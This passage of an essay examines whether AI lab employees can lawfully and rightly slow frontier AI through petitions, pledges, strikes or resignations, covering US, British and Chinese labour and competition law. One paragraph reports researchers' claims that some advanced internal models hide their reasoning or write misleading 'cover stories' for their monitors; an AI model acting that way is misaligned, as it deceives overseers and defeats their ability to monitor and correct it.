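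### The response from management

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei promised to admit independent evaluators to Anthropic. They would be free to publish their findings without the company's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

Coxon may have affected the timing of this promise more than its content, because Amodei gave other reasons for it and a company is unlikely to design such an arrangement from scratch in four days. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported on the same day that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. That decision is even harder to attribute to the resignation, because OpenAI's timetable had already been slipping towards 2027.

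The evaluators could do part of what worried insiders do now. They can see what happens inside a lab and tell the public about it without having to give up company shares. But they have no power to halt a lab's work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, quotes the banking law expert Julie Andersen Hill on Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. American examiners inside large banks can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. Hill said that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the evaluators will look a lot like an internal compliance department.

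Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for the big labs, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but he thought they could make a company face an overlooked risk before deciding whether to release a model. Safety staff now have roughly the same power, and Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence shows how limited it is.

Critics also objected to letting the industry design its own restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

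The companies kept building, and OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, eleven days before Coxon left. By November, Anthropic's evaluators had started work, and Amodei was proposing laws that would include speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. But Wright describes employees of both companies who had begun to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning to listen. Staff pressure may have helped bring in outside monitors, though it had not yet produced a slowdown that satisfied the people asking for one.

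### The cases for staying and for leaving

Those who stay usually argue that the danger depends on who builds AI and how. Amodei argues that developers can change the chance of disaster through training, testing and restraint, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. On this view, a careful researcher who leaves makes disaster slightly more likely. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would mean more if the company said what would change its mind.

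The DeepMind researcher in the 2025 debate argued on more practical grounds. They believed that their research and their influence on the company both reduced the risk, and that publicly demanding a ban would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing or annoy colleagues. They doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly call for all labs, including their own, to be shut down, and thought an internal memo would do more to change a lab's culture.

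A critic of the labs replied that even 12 respected people at one company could make the subject easier to discuss, first among colleagues and eventually among executives. The critic also worried that cheerful interviews about alignment research make listeners think scientists have the problem under control, and argued that a company that stops researchers from saying in passing that the situation is crazy probably won't let them change anything more important. This last argument is persuasive for labs that impose such limits, but less so for Anthropic, where Hubinger and Marks said far more than that.

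Kokotajlo's case for leaving is about lab employees' promise to do good later. He told New York Magazine that he had repeatedly heard them say they would gain power first, then use it to get good regulation and make AI safer. He called this a moral debt. A lab gains power by advancing the technology it considers dangerous, and as long as it has competitors, it can always put off repaying the debt.

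Hirschman noticed the same trap in organisations whose failures harm everyone. Someone who leaves an AI lab still has to live in the world it affects, unlike a customer who stops eating at a bad restaurant. This is a good reason to stay and fight. But as the lab gets worse, its worried employees may increasingly believe that only their presence prevents something worse, so they find it harder to leave when leaving makes most sense.

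Coxon said that working at a lab is one way of coping with powerlessness, because people who can watch the next model being trained feel a little safer. People who leave lose their colleagues, computing power and inside information as well as their salary. After Kokotajlo quit, one researcher told him that he was nobody now and asked who would protect him.

Some people keep their influence after leaving. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and left in 2024, founded AVERI, an organisation that wants independent auditors, rather than the companies themselves, to check the labs' safety measures. People inside a lab can also have less influence than their job titles suggest. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led work on its framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. After resigning, he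 wrote in The Atlantic in October that he and his colleagues had rushed from one launch to the next, with hardly any time to consider fundamental change.

These accounts are a biased sample. People who found they could change things are more likely to have stayed, and people who couldn't are more likely to have left and given interviews. Both groups also have a motive to believe they chose well.

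A researcher who is unsure whether to stay could choose a specific test of their influence and set a deadline. For example, they might get colleagues to join them in asking the lab to let evaluators publish without redactions by next June. If the lab agrees, the researcher has evidence that staying works. If it refuses, they have less influence to lose by leaving than they thought, and some of those colleagues might leave with them.

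## What legal risks do employees run?

Employees who organise against their own company risk losing their jobs, their shares and sometimes their right to stay in the country. If they organise with the staff of rival companies, they might also face accusations of breaking competition law. No court has ruled on a pledge to stop AI work, so assessing the risk means combining settled law with inference from cases about other kinds of disputes, such as those over cold workshops, Soviet cargo and lawyers' fees.

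Most American employees work "at will", which means they can quit at any time and the company can fire them for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect them, because it restrains the government and not private employers. Employees therefore need a law that bars the company from punishing them for the particular thing they did.

### Acting together without a union

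The most important US law protecting employees who act collectively is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions and to engage in other "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Employers may not fire people for exercising these rights, and a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces the law.

Employees have this right even if they have no union. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). In January 1959, the furnace at a Baltimore factory had broken down and the temperature outside had fallen to 11°F (−12°C). Seven of the eight machinists on the day shift went home together, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The Court held that the company had to reinstate them with back pay. The law protected their walkout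 even though they had made no specific demand first and had broken a company rule against leaving. The Court also held that it did not matter whether walking out was wise.

Section 7 also protects employees who support workers at other companies. In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), a Texas paper company had stopped its staff from handing out a union newsletter. The newsletter criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage, though the staff already earned more than that, and urged staff to write to legislators about a law that weakened unions. The company argued that section 7 covered only disputes it had the power to settle. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, and held that employees may help workers elsewhere and appeal to legislators for better conditions.

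But the Court added that section 7 does not cover causes that have too little to do with people's interests as employees, and left the NLRB to decide which causes those are. In 2004 the NLRB ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for their patients, not about their own working conditions. The machinists had left a cold building to protect themselves. A researcher who stops work because AI might kill everyone is also trying to protect themselves, but a company would argue that the case is closer to the nurses'.

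Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they criticise their company. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television station to fire technicians who, during a contract dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court considered this disloyal. Lab employees who publicly call their company's models a threat to humanity without mentioning their own jobs might lose protection in the same way. Anthropic's tolerance of Evan Hubinger's and Samuel Marks's warnings does not mean that the law required it to keep employing them.

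### Is the speed of AI a working condition?

Specialists have mostly doubted that section 7 protects protests over what a company does to the public. OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech* concludes that walkouts over such issues "almost certainly" fall outside it. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Board Instructs Employers That Non-Work Political Activity Isn't Protected* reports that the NLRB's lawyers recommended dismissing a case about an employee who had testified to a local council about policy reform. The lawyers reasoned that the employee had spoken for the community at large and had not raised any concern about employment.

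The fullest official guidance on political protest is *Guideline Memorandum Concerning Unfair Labor Practice Charges Involving Political Advocacy* (Meisburg, 2008), which the NLRB's chief prosecutor at the time issued after employers disciplined workers for joining demonstrations over immigration bills. It sets out two tests. The cause must be directly connected to a specific employment concern of the people involved, and they must pursue it by acceptable means. Employees who campaign peacefully in their own time pass the second test. Those who leave work to campaign may have to obey the company's ordinary attendance rules, if it applies them to everyone.

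AI researchers could raise an employment concern, that automated AI research may take their jobs. There is a precedent in the Ninth Circuit's *Kaiser Engineers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976). Engineers had written to legislators about rules on admitting foreign engineers, which could affect their job security. The court held that the company had broken the law by punishing them and by interrogating and threatening staff. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention its signers' own jobs. A petition that did would have a better claim to legal protection.

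The same argument is weaker for a strike. In a footnote in *Eastex*, the Supreme Court suggested that employees might be free to speak about something their employer cannot control but not to put economic pressure on the employer over it. Google can't pass a law or sign a treaty with China, so Google staff who strike until Congress acts could face this objection. They could avoid it by demanding that Google slow its own work, but Google would reply that they were trying to run the business.

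Companies have strong legal support for refusing to negotiate over some business decisions. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to negotiate with their union over the decision, only over its effects on them. By the same reasoning, a lab would probably not have to bargain over when to train or release a model, even if all its researchers joined a union. Whether it may punish employees for protesting is a separate question that depends on section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act.

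A union might have more success with automation. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court required a company to bargain before it replaced unionised maintenance workers with contractors to save money. If a lab replaced researchers with AI to cut its wage bill, a union could argue that this was the same. The lab would probably answer that it wanted to speed up research, not save on staff, and that *First National Maintenance* left such choices to management. The NLRB has not ruled on a case in which workers lost their jobs to AI. Companies can also agree to limits that the law does not require them to bargain over, and American dockers have won a contract that bans fully automated equipment.

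The 2026 LessWrong proposal for resigning over red lines called it "a bit of a push" to treat a lab's safety policy as a term of employment, expected team leaders to be ineligible for a union, and doubted that researchers with visas and unvested shares would strike. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, largely disagreed and persuaded the proposal's author that a union was possible. Both views can be partly right. Researchers can form a union without first proving that a company must bargain over the speed of AI development. The union could negotiate over pay, dismissals and transfers between projects, and would give staff a way to organise. But labs don't have to bargain together because, as Andrias points out, each employer has to negotiate only with its own employees.

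### Senior staff have less protection

Congress excluded supervisors from the Act in 1947. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement on the company's behalf to, for example, hire, fire, discipline or direct others. Leading a project doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor. A researcher who suggests experiments to three colleagues probably isn't one, but a researcher who assigns their work and is answerable for it may be.

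The Supreme Court has also held that labor law doesn't protect managers who help set company policy, even if nobody reports to them. In 1980 it counted Yeshiva University's professors as managers because they effectively decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. A lab could make the same argument about senior researchers who choose what to train. If it succeeded, the employees who could delay a model most by refusing to work would have the least protection. No court has decided how the rule applies to a frontier lab, and a company would probably have to make its case separately for each employee.

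### Walkouts and leave

A company can't fire employees for joining a walkout that has a lawful aim and form, but it may be able to replace them permanently. The NLRB's *The Right to Strike* distinguishes economic strikers, who strike for gains such as better pay or conditions, from people striking against illegal conduct by their employer. A company can permanently replace economic strikers. Replaced strikers who ask to return go on a preferential hiring list and wait for a vacancy, according to the NLRB's *Right to Strike and Picket*.

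This rule comes from *Mackay Radio* (1938), in which a telegraph company brought in staff from other cities to keep its San Francisco office running during a strike. The company lost because it had refused to take back the strikers who were most active in the union. But the Court remarked that the company had no duty to dismiss the replacements to make room for strikers. Kaltenbach explains in *When It Comes to Economic Strikes* that an employer still may not use replacement to punish people for striking, but he thinks the right to strike remains largely an illusion for most workers.

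Pretraining researchers take longer to replace than telegraph operators, so the threat of permanent replacement may be weaker at a lab. If the lab illegally fired the organisers of a petition and their colleagues walked out in protest, it could not permanently replace those colleagues, even if they also had economic reasons for striking.

Approved leave is safer than a strike, because researchers who all book a holiday in August are using a benefit the company has granted. A manager who learns of the plan can usually refuse the leave, though, and researchers who stay away anyway are on strike. Repeated short absences are riskier than a single long one, because the NLRB does not protect people who plan to strike, return to work and then strike again.

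Staff at one lab may also want to walk out in support of staff at another. The NLRB's *Important information about strikes* confirms that employees can have a right to strike in sympathy, but a no-strike clause in a union contract may take it away. Unions also cannot call a strike to force one company to stop doing business with another. For example, a union would probably break the law if it called a strike at Google to make the company stop supplying computing power to Anthropic, even though Google could lawfully choose to stop.

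### Refusing only some of the work

A partial strike, in which people do some of their work and refuse the rest, is among the riskiest options in the United States. Landry (2016), in *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, explains that partial and intermittent strikes lose legal protection because of their form, regardless of the strikers' goals. The reasoning is that employees should not collect their pay while deciding which parts of the job to do. The rule is old and has many critics. Truthout's *A Strike Is a Strike and Only a Strike* objects that Congress never wrote this limit into the National Labor Relations Act, and adds that employees can be fired even for slowing down in proportion to a pay cut.

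*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would let signers keep their pledge by coming to work but doing only safety research. Under American law, this is probably riskier than taking leave or walking out, which seem more drastic, because the company could fire everyone who limited their work this way. The research strikes discussed at DeepMind would carry the same risk if staff held them in California. Researchers could reduce the risk by asking managers for a transfer to safety work before refusing other work, since a transfer the company approves is not a strike.

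A sit-in is no safer, because the Supreme Court decided in 1939 that employees who occupy a workplace and refuse to work lose legal protection. Google employees faced this risk in April 2024, when they held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the fired workers complained to the NLRB that Google had violated their right to organise, while Google said it had fired them for disrupting its business. The workers had to defend both the form of their protest and its aim of ending the contract.

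### What happens after an illegal firing?

A fired employee has six months to bring a complaint to the NLRB. If it succeeds, the usual remedy is reinstatement and lost pay, minus anything they earned elsewhere in the meantime. A researcher who soon found another well-paid job might receive little, although they could argue that the award should include shares that would have vested. The NLRB cannot fine the company, and Andrias calls the penalties for illegal firing "nearly nonexistent".

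The process is also slow. Google fired Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers in late 2019, saying they had violated its security policies. About a year later, the NLRB's prosecutors accused Google of illegally firing them to discourage other employees from organising, CBS News reported. That accusation only started formal proceedings. Such delays matter to researchers who think they may soon lose their power to slow AI.

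For much of 2025 the Board had too few members to decide cases. The Nation (2025) describes an organiser at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate the output of Google's AI, who had "little legal recourse" after losing his job that February. The Board can now decide cases again, but OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that the Board's Republican majority may reconsider several precedents. Stanford's resident assistants, the students who staff its dormitories, withdrew their petition partly to avoid giving the Board a chance to overturn a ruling that helps student workers elsewhere. Lab employees with an unusual case might also have to choose between pursuing it and protecting a precedent that helps other workers.

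State law can fill some gaps. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI staff are based, bars employers from controlling employees' political activities or influencing those activities by threatening their jobs. This law does not exclude supervisors. It would probably protect someone who signed a petition to Congress, even if the petition did not concern working conditions, but it is unlikely to protect someone who stopped work.

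### Could a pledge break competition law?

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back new models, customers could accuse them of restricting output, as companies in a cartel do to raise prices. Employees who produced the same result by stopping work together might face a similar claim. A company or customer that wins such a case can collect three times its losses, and prosecutors can seek up to ten years in prison. Criminal charges against researchers who openly stopped work for safety seem very unlikely, but fear of a lawsuit could deter people from joining.

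Employees could not defend themselves by proving that the AI race is dangerous. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued that it should be allowed to ban competitive bids because competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that judges could not make an exception because competition might be harmful.

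Employees have an exemption from antitrust law that companies lack. Congress declared in section 6 of the Clayton Act of 1914 that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", so a union is not in itself an illegal cartel. Judges read the law narrowly and kept issuing orders against strikes, so in 1932 Congress passed the Norris–LaGuardia Act, which bars federal courts from stopping most peaceful strikes in a "labor dispute". The term includes disputes between people in the same industry, even if they do not work for the same company.

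The Supreme Court combined these laws in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). The carpenters' union had struck against the brewer Anheuser-Busch for giving certain jobs to another union's members, and the government prosecuted the union's leaders. The Court threw out the charges. It held that a union is exempt if it "acts in its self-interest and does not combine with non-labor groups", and that judges should not ask whether its goals are wise or selfish. In 2022, a federal appeals court extended the exemption to jockeys in Puerto Rico who refused to race in a dispute over pay, although they were independent contractors.

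The exemption would almost certainly cover researchers from three labs who struck together for higher pay. It is much less certain to cover a strike to slow AI development, which would have to count as a labour dispute and serve the strikers' own interests as workers. Researchers who demanded a right to refuse dangerous projects, or protection from being replaced by AI, would have a stronger case than those who demanded only a slowdown. But a judge might treat such demands as a pretext if the researchers had added them only to qualify for the exemption.

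Two Supreme Court decisions from 1982 show how unpredictable the legal consequences of a political strike can be. American dockers had refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. In one case, the Court refused to order them back to work because their employer's claim that they had broken a no-strike promise counted as a labour dispute, even if their motive was political. In the other, it allowed an importer to sue their union for an illegal boycott because the union had hurt a company that had no part in the dispute. A judge might similarly refuse to order AI researchers back to work but let someone other than their employer sue them for damages.

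### Why executives should stay out

The exemption weakens when companies join in. In *Allen Bradley* (1945), an electricians' union in New York made agreements with local manufacturers and contractors that kept out equipment made elsewhere. Its members got more work and higher wages, and the companies got higher prices. The union could have pursued many of the same goals alone, but the Supreme Court held that it lost the exemption by helping businesses control the market.

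Executives' signatures helped make *Pacing the Frontier* credible, but they would add legal risk to a pledge to stop work. If Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a joint pledge to stop capabilities work, a court could reasonably treat it as an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. The risk would also rise if managers helped choose the start date or a company offered full pay to anyone who took part. The safest course is for employees to write and run the pledge themselves, though that would not settle whether it counts as a labour dispute. Signers of the July letter were aware of the wider problem. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote, in a comment Mowshowitz reprints, that coordinating a slowdown would raise "a host of eg antitrust issues".

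The letter itself carried little risk, despite the executives' support, because it only asked the government to act. Under the *Noerr–Pennington* doctrine, named after two cases from the 1960s, even rivals may lobby together for laws that would reduce competition. In the first case, railways had campaigned publicly for laws against the trucking industry. The Supreme Court found no violation of the Sherman Act, because any restraint on trade would come from the government.

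Stopping work to make the government act can violate antitrust law. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who regularly defended poor people in criminal cases, refused to take new ones until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. The lawyers were free to lobby for higher fees, but their boycott restrained trade before the city changed anything. Because they were in business for themselves, they also could not use antitrust law's exemption for labour.

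A pledge to stop building AI until Congress passes a law would look similar in form. Unlike the lawyers, the researchers could argue that they are employees and are not asking for money. In 1982, the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by civil rights campaigners who sought equality rather than a business advantage, but that same year it refused to protect the dockers' political boycott.

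Researchers who act mainly for humanity therefore have a better claim to be political protesters but a weaker one to be workers in a labour dispute. The reverse is true if they act mainly to save their own jobs. A court might accept both claims or reject both.

### Contracts, secrets and visas

A court would probably not hold researchers to a promise to stop work. American courts rarely order people to perform, or refrain from, personal work for others, and would struggle to calculate damages for the harm done by one person who kept working. California also voids most agreements not to practise a lawful profession, which could include a promise to avoid capabilities work for six months. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right not to join concerted activity. Probably only conscience and the opinion of colleagues would keep signers to their word.

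A lab can enforce many of its contracts with employees. Employees can say they object to their work, but if they publish a training method or an unreleased model's design to prove their point, the lab can sue them for revealing trade secrets. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection may not help someone who believes a project is very dangerous but knows it is legal.

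Resigning is usually lawful, because at-will employees owe the company no further work. Employees who resign have no right to return, and normally lose any shares that have not vested. A company that lawfully fires someone can usually cancel their unvested shares too. During a strike or unpaid leave, vesting may continue, pause or stop, depending on the share plan. A union contract could provide for vesting to continue during a strike and for help with visas, but the union would first have to win one.

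Striking and resigning carry very different immigration risks for researchers on H-1B visas. After a job ends, they normally have up to 60 days, or until their permission to stay runs out if that is sooner, to find another sponsor, change to a different immigration status or leave the country. Joining a strike does not in itself break the terms of the visa, so a walkout does not start the 60 days. If the company fires a striker, however, the 60 days start, and they will run out long before the NLRB can decide whether the firing was legal.

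The LessWrong proposal suggests that non-profits could sponsor people who resign, because many non-profits are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas. Most researchers who already have the visa can change employers without counting towards the limit again. The new job must also be real, which is a harder condition to meet. A charity could hire a pretraining researcher to study AI safety, but could not sponsor someone merely for having left OpenAI.

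### Britain and China

British law gives no general right to strike. Strikers usually break their employment contracts, and the law protects unions from being sued for organising a strike only if they follow strict rules. The strike must be part of a "trade dispute" between workers and their own employer, mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. In 1983 the Court of Appeal ruled against telecoms engineers who refused to connect a private rival to British Telecom's network, because it thought their dispute was mainly about government policy rather than their jobs. A strike at Google DeepMind only to slow AI would probably fail the same test.

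A dispute over a right to refuse certain work might count as a trade dispute. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting a football match to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the staff had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. DeepMind's union members want a similar right to refuse work. But later judges warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into a trade dispute just by asking the company to put the union's politics into a contract.

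The union also has to hold a postal or other approved ballot, win a majority and give the company notice, which has been ten days since February 2026. Traditionally, at least half of those entitled to vote have had to take part, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for ending that requirement. If the union follows the rules, firing people for joining the strike is unfair dismissal. Unlike American law, these rules also cover action short of a strike, so a research strike could be lawful in London but a firing offence in San Francisco. However, the company could refuse to pay for partial work, and the notice requirement would prevent the strikers from acting in secret.

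Sympathy strikes are unlawful in Britain, so DeepMind's staff could not lawfully strike in support of people at Anthropic. A strike across several companies would need a separate dispute and ballot at each employer. Competition law is a smaller risk than in the United States, because British and European rules apply to businesses, and employees do not normally count as businesses.

In China, workers may join only unions that belong to the official federation, which the Communist Party controls. The country removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. Strikes still happen, and no law bans all of them, but the authorities have prosecuted labour organisers for disturbing public order. An employee can usually resign with 30 days' notice. Researchers at DeepSeek or Alibaba could therefore resign individually much more safely than they could join a public pledge, especially one organised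 by foreigners to slow an industry the government considers vital.

### Comparing the options

The table applies US law to an ordinary employee, not a supervisor, whose main aim is to slow AI for the public's safety.

| Action | Settled law | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Joint petition to government | Competition law allows it, even if companies sign too. Section 7 covers appeals to legislators about employees' own interests. | Little risk of a lawsuit. Section 7 may not prevent firing if signers raise no employment concern, but California law probably would. |
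| Published pledge | Employees may plan protected action together. | Signers probably have no more protection than the action they promise. Courts are unlikely to enforce the pledge. Executives' signatures increase the competition risk. |
| Coordinated leave | Employees may take leave that the company has approved. | Staying away after a refusal would count as a walkout. Rivals' staff who coordinate long absences might face a competition claim. |
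| Refusal of some tasks | Partial strikes are unprotected, so the company can fire people for them. | Doing only safety research without permission would very likely count as a partial strike. |
| Walkout | The company cannot fire people for a protected strike, but can permanently replace economic strikers. | A strike only for public safety may be unprotected. The labour exemption from competition law is uncertain. |
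| Mass resignation | At-will employees may leave, but have no right to return or to keep unvested shares. H-1B workers have up to 60 days. | A competition claim is possible if rivals' staff resign together to restrict output, but nobody has tested one. |

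## Should employees decide how fast AI is developed?

Whether a stoppage is right is a separate question from whether it is lawful or breaks a contract. People who defend a stoppage may be making any of three claims: that a researcher may refuse work they think is wrong, that a group of researchers may refuse together, or that a group may use its refusal to set the pace of AI for everyone. Few people deny the first claim, and arguments for a stoppage often start there, but it does not imply that researchers may decide how soon the rest of the world gets more powerful AI.

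### Conscience and pressure

Employees who try to slow AI development need a stronger justification than those who only refuse to work on it, because they are trying to stop other people's work too. Similarly, a pacifist who lies down in front of a troop train needs a stronger justification than one who refuses to fight but takes a hospital job while the war goes on. The test for a researcher is whether they would be satisfied if somebody else did the work. DeepMind's union members have asked for a right to decline projects, which Google could grant while giving those projects to other people. That would not satisfy strikers who want to delay Gemini, because their strike fails if other people do the work.

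Refusing together is harder to judge than refusing alone. It is hard to see why 100 researchers who are each entitled to quit shouldn't be entitled to quit on the same day, but a group can affect outsiders in ways that none of its members could alone. One baker who closes for a week causes little trouble, but if all the bakers in a town agree to close, the town has no bread. They may have a good reason, but each baker's right to take a holiday isn't enough to justify all of them closing at once.

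People who sign a conditional pledge can't justify a stoppage by conscience alone either. They continue work they consider dangerous until enough colleagues sign, whereas someone who thought the work simply wrong would stop whatever the others did. Signers can reply that continuing is excusable only while stopping on their own would achieve nothing, and that they lose this excuse once enough people are ready to stop. This position is reasonable but depends on what the stoppage would achieve, so signers have to defend its effects on everyone else.

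Ordinary strikes also hurt outsiders. A rail strike strands passengers who have no part in the dispute, and many people accept this because the strikers are bargaining over their own pay and conditions. Researchers who strike over the speed of AI development are instead bargaining over a decision that belongs to everybody.

### The case for giving staff a say

In her essay on AI workers, also published in IPS Journal as *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*, Kate Andrias argues that "decisions cannot be made by executives and investors alone" and that workers must have a say in what they build, whom it serves and how people use it. She notes that American autoworkers turned low-wage jobs into the backbone of the middle class, and that their union's leaders later supported the civil rights movement. This history is a good reply to the view that organised workers only help themselves.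 But Andrias asks for a say, which is less than the power to decide how fast AI is developed, and the autoworkers had no comparable power over how many cars the country should have.

Mills mainly argues that staff see dangers first. As a recent example, she cites researchers who said that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't discover this themselves, so they have good reason to listen to staff. However, knowing about a danger doesn't determine how much of it other people should accept. An engineer may be the only person who knows that a dam has a 5% chance of failing this year, but the people living below it should decide whether to move, pay for repairs or take the risk.

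But if the dam may fail tonight and nobody can reach the mayor, the engineer could be right to open the sluices without permission, even if that floods some fields. Regulators are slow and AI is moving quickly, so researchers could face a similar emergency. That would justify delaying development until someone with authority can decide, but it wouldn't justify giving researchers general power over the pace of AI.

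Staff also share responsibility for what they help build, which is a strong reason to let them leave or decline a project. It is a weaker reason to let them stop colleagues who have thought about the same dangers and want to continue.

The best argument for going further is that the present pace isn't democratic either, since a few unelected executives and investors set it. In the discussion under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one commenter called advancing AI capabilities now both immoral and undemocratic. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

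If the public has little control over the pace of AI development now, a stoppage by employees would take little control away from the public. But replacing one unelected group with another would not give the public more control. The argument supports an employee veto better than it supports letting employees set the pace themselves. With a veto, executives would have to persuade the people who understand the models before going ahead.

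### The case against

The most powerful employees are a very small group. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, Axios, 2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers whose approval the companies may need for any deal they make with the Trump administration, with one another or internationally. Those researchers could reject an agreement to slow down as well as one to speed up. Voters can't remove a pretraining team the way they can remove a president who handles AI badly.

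Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, want a lasting ban on advanced AI research. They think labour movements angry about job losses could win one more easily than AI safety organisations run by "a small elite". A movement of millions would also have a better claim to speak for the public. But their plan relies on automation hurting many workers quickly, and they consider supporting policies that speed up automation. They admit that this is "ethically dubious", though they think it less so than a proposal by another group of philosophers to let AI accidents happen and use the alarm to get a ban.

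Lab staff face a version of this problem too. Researchers can stop improving the next model without making the public less protected from the current one, but if they stopped monitoring a model that people already use, they would endanger the public to strengthen their own bargaining position. The May 2026 pledge avoids this by letting signers continue safety research.

Delay also hurts people who would benefit from better AI. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* but sides with those who want AI to end death and disease. McCoy fears a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Suppose advanced AI will eventually save 10,000 lives a day, and a stoppage delays these benefits by three months. About 900,000 people would then die who would otherwise have lived. If the stoppage also cuts the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000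 lives on average, and the two effects would nearly cancel out.

Someone who expects the stoppage to reduce the risk by a whole percentage point will think it is obviously right, while someone who expects no reduction will think it kills 900,000 people for nothing. These figures are invented, but researchers who stopped work would be using a similar estimate to decide for patients who had never heard of their pledge. A 75-year-old with cancer might also reasonably accept a gamble on faster progress that a healthy 30-year-old would refuse.

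Elected governments may also want fast AI development, and the current US administration mostly does. Critics on its side of politics doubt the researchers' good faith. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, wrote of the Anthropic employees who backed Coxon, "They're trying to gain power by causing a panic." It still said that the government should take their concerns seriously and that it would be unwise to let AI companies do whatever they wanted.

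A government that wants AI developed quickly has a claim to set policy. But American law, while it permits companies to build frontier models, doesn't require anyone to help build them. David Sacks argues that the companies don't need Washington's approval to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). If he is right, it is hard to see why their researchers would need it.

Many people whom AI will affect also cannot vote in US elections. Christian Ryan, a foreign national at Anthropic, wrote under *Pacing the Frontier* that American support for pacing AI mattered to everyone's prosperity. An election that favours speed gives the US government a mandate only from Americans.

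Some of the researchers who want the option to slow down don't want to make the decision themselves. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose comments Mowshowitz reprints, strongly agrees that decisions about pace should go "through democratic processes rather than left to individual labs", and wants labs to disclose more for the same reason. On this view, employees can best support democratic decisions by telling the public what is going on.

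### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions don't settle who should decide, and can make the problem worse. Suppose several people could each do something that would affect everyone, and each will do it only if they believe it would help. Some will overestimate the benefits, and if any of them can act alone, whoever overestimates the most will in effect decide for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

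In their model, each person's estimate of a plan's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the plan is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the plan is good. If *p* is this chance and *N* people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. It is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

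The unilateralist's curse affects building AI as well as stopping it. If seven labs can each train a dangerous model, the lab that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. So the curse by itself is not a reason to favour either building AI or stopping it.

Two acts of conscience by the physicist Joseph Rotblat affected other people very differently. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first told nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, by Bostrom and colleagues' account, set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat, but his resignation couldn't undo the course to which he had committed others by speaking up, and the Americans built the bomb without him.

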